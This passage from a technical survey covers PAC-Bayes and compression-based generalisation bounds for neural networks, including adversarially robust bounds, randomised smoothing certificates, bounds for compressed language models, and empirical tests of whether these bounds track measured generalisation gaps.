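Neyshabur and colleagues turned PAC-Bayes bounds into bounds for the trained network itself. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, restate their lemma. Suppose that, with probability at least $1/2$, adding the noise to the weights changes no output by more than $\gamma/4$ on any input. Then the trained network's true error is at most the fraction of training examples with margin $\gamma$ or less, plus

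$$4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q,Q_0)+\log(6n/\delta)}{n-1}}.$$

More noise makes the divergence smaller, so the best choice is the most noise the network can tolerate. In a layer of width $h$, noise of size $s$ per weight has a spectral norm of order $s\sqrt h$, and the other layers amplify its effect by the product of their spectral norms. The largest tolerable $s$ is therefore inversely proportional to that product, which makes the bound depend on the norms.

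As in the Rademacher proofs, an attacker complicates this because the worst input changes with the weights. Farnia and colleagues extended the method to three specific attacks in 2018. For a single gradient step, they assumed, as Gao and Wang later did, that the gradient always has length at least $\kappa>0$. Their bound contains an additional factor that grows with

$$C=\frac\varepsilon\kappa\Big(\prod_{i=1}^D\|A_i\|_\sigma\Big)\sum_{i=1}^D\prod_{j=1}^i\|A_j\|_\sigma .$$

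With 18 layers of spectral norm 1, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\kappa=0.01$, $C$ is 90. The result certifies the network only against the attack in question.

Xiao, Sun and Luo removed both the assumption and the factor. As in the covering argument for deep networks, a change in the weights that barely alters the margin at any input barely alters the worst-case margin either. The noise can therefore be as large as before, apart from the effect of slightly longer inputs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all ReLU networks of depth $D$ and width $h$, the true adversarial error exceeds the fraction of training examples with worst-case margin $\gamma$ or less by at most a constant times

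$$\sqrt{\frac{(X+\varepsilon)^2D^2h\log(Dh)\,\Phi+\log(Dn/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}},\qquad \Phi=\prod_{i=1}^D\|A_i\|_\sigma^2\ \sum_{i=1}^D\frac{\|A_i\|_F^2}{\|A_i\|_\sigma^2}.$$

This certifies the trained network against every Euclidean attack of length up to $\varepsilon$. For per-pixel attacks there is again an extra factor of $\sqrt d$.

A network with 18 layers of width 789 has 11.2 million weights. With 50,000 examples, and with $X+\varepsilon$, $\gamma$ and all spectral norms set to 1, the expression in the bound is about 30 even if every weight matrix has rank one. It is about 830 if every matrix has full rank.

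Xiao, Sun and Luo suggest that larger values of $\Phi$ after adversarial training may explain why robust generalisation is so poor. This could account for differences between networks, but not for why a single network, such as VGG-19, has a wider generalisation gap under attack than without it, because $\Phi$ depends only on the weights and is the same in both cases. The bound is still larger under attack because the margin $\gamma$ is smaller.

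Jin and colleagues allow the noise in different weights to be correlated. Their bound leads to a training penalty on these correlations. The penalty improved robust accuracy in their experiments, and it can be useful for training even if the bound is vacuous.

### A certificate for smoothed random networks

Mustafa and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous adversarial bounds for neural networks, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They combine PAC-Bayes with randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an input and returns the most common prediction. If one class is predicted for a large enough share of the noisy copies (84% when $R=\sigma$), no attack of Euclidean length $R$ can change the result.

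The certificate takes four steps:

1. Draw several networks from $Q$ and run each on many noisy copies of every training image.
2. Count an image as an error if the winning class is wrong or its share is too small to rule out an attack of length $R$. This count is at least the adversarial training error, except for errors in estimating the shares.
3. Add allowances for the limited number of networks and noisy copies.
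4. Put the result into the PAC-Bayes bound.

Step 2 avoids the HR experiments' reliance on PGD, which can miss the worst perturbation.

Adding noise only to the weights would make robustness worse. For a linear classifier, a Euclidean attack lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|$, and noise makes the weight vector longer. If a vector of 3,072 weights has length 1, noise of 0.05 per weight typically raises its length to 2.9, so the attack lowers the margin nearly three times as much. Smoothing the inputs limits how fast the prediction probabilities can change, whatever the weights.

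The guarantee covers the average adversarial error of a smoothed network with randomly drawn weights, even if the attacker knows which weights were drawn. It does not cover the single network at the centre of $Q$, and it applies only to Euclidean attacks. To cover every change of up to 8/255 per pixel on CIFAR-10, $R$ would have to be 1.74. With noise of 0.5 per pixel, half the full brightness range, the network would then have to assign 99.97% of the noisy copies to the winning class.

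### Compressed language models

For ordinary losses, non-vacuous bounds now exist for large language models. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) restricts training to a small set of directions in weight space and then compresses the trained weights. The bound works like the one for a finite class, with the length of the compressed file in place of $\log|\mathcal F|$. A bound of this type on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images falls below 50% only if the network fits into about 4.5 kilobytes.

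The guarantee applies to the compressed model and to new documents from the same source as the training data. A later version by Lotfi and colleagues treats individual tokens (words or parts of words) as the data and applies to models with up to 70 billion weights. It bounds the loss on newly drawn next tokens that follow contexts from the training text, which is weaker than a guarantee for new documents. Neither result covers attacks or data from a different source.

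*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) aims to give a bound for the trained model itself. Like any bound that starts from the ordinary training loss, this bound needs a term that detects memorised labels.

### Do the bounds track measured gaps?

A bound that is a million times too large could still help in choosing between two networks if it ranked them correctly. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang and colleagues (2020) tested more than 40 measures, taken from bounds and earlier experiments, on more than 10,000 convolutional networks that differed in settings such as width, depth and learning rate. They compared each measure with the networks' measured gaps. Many norm-based measures did poorly, and some ranked networks in the wrong order. The best measures came from PAC-Bayes bounds and were based on how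 much noise the weights can tolerate.

Averages over many networks can hide failures, however. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite et al., 2020) instead looks at the worst results across experimental settings. In some settings, each measure tested was no better than chance at predicting which of two networks would generalise better. Norm-based bounds clearly fail in this way as the sample size grows, because they rise while the test error falls.

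*Fantastic Robustness Measures* (Kim et al., 2023) compared more than 1,300 CIFAR-10 networks in a study of adversarial training and found that how useful a measure was depended on the training set-up. More recently, Xiao and colleagues studied 88 VGG networks. Their comparison of ordinary and adversarial training cannot show that larger norms cause larger generalisation gaps, because the two methods differ in many other ways. Their weight-decay runs, in which the gap shrank along with the norms, test this more directly.
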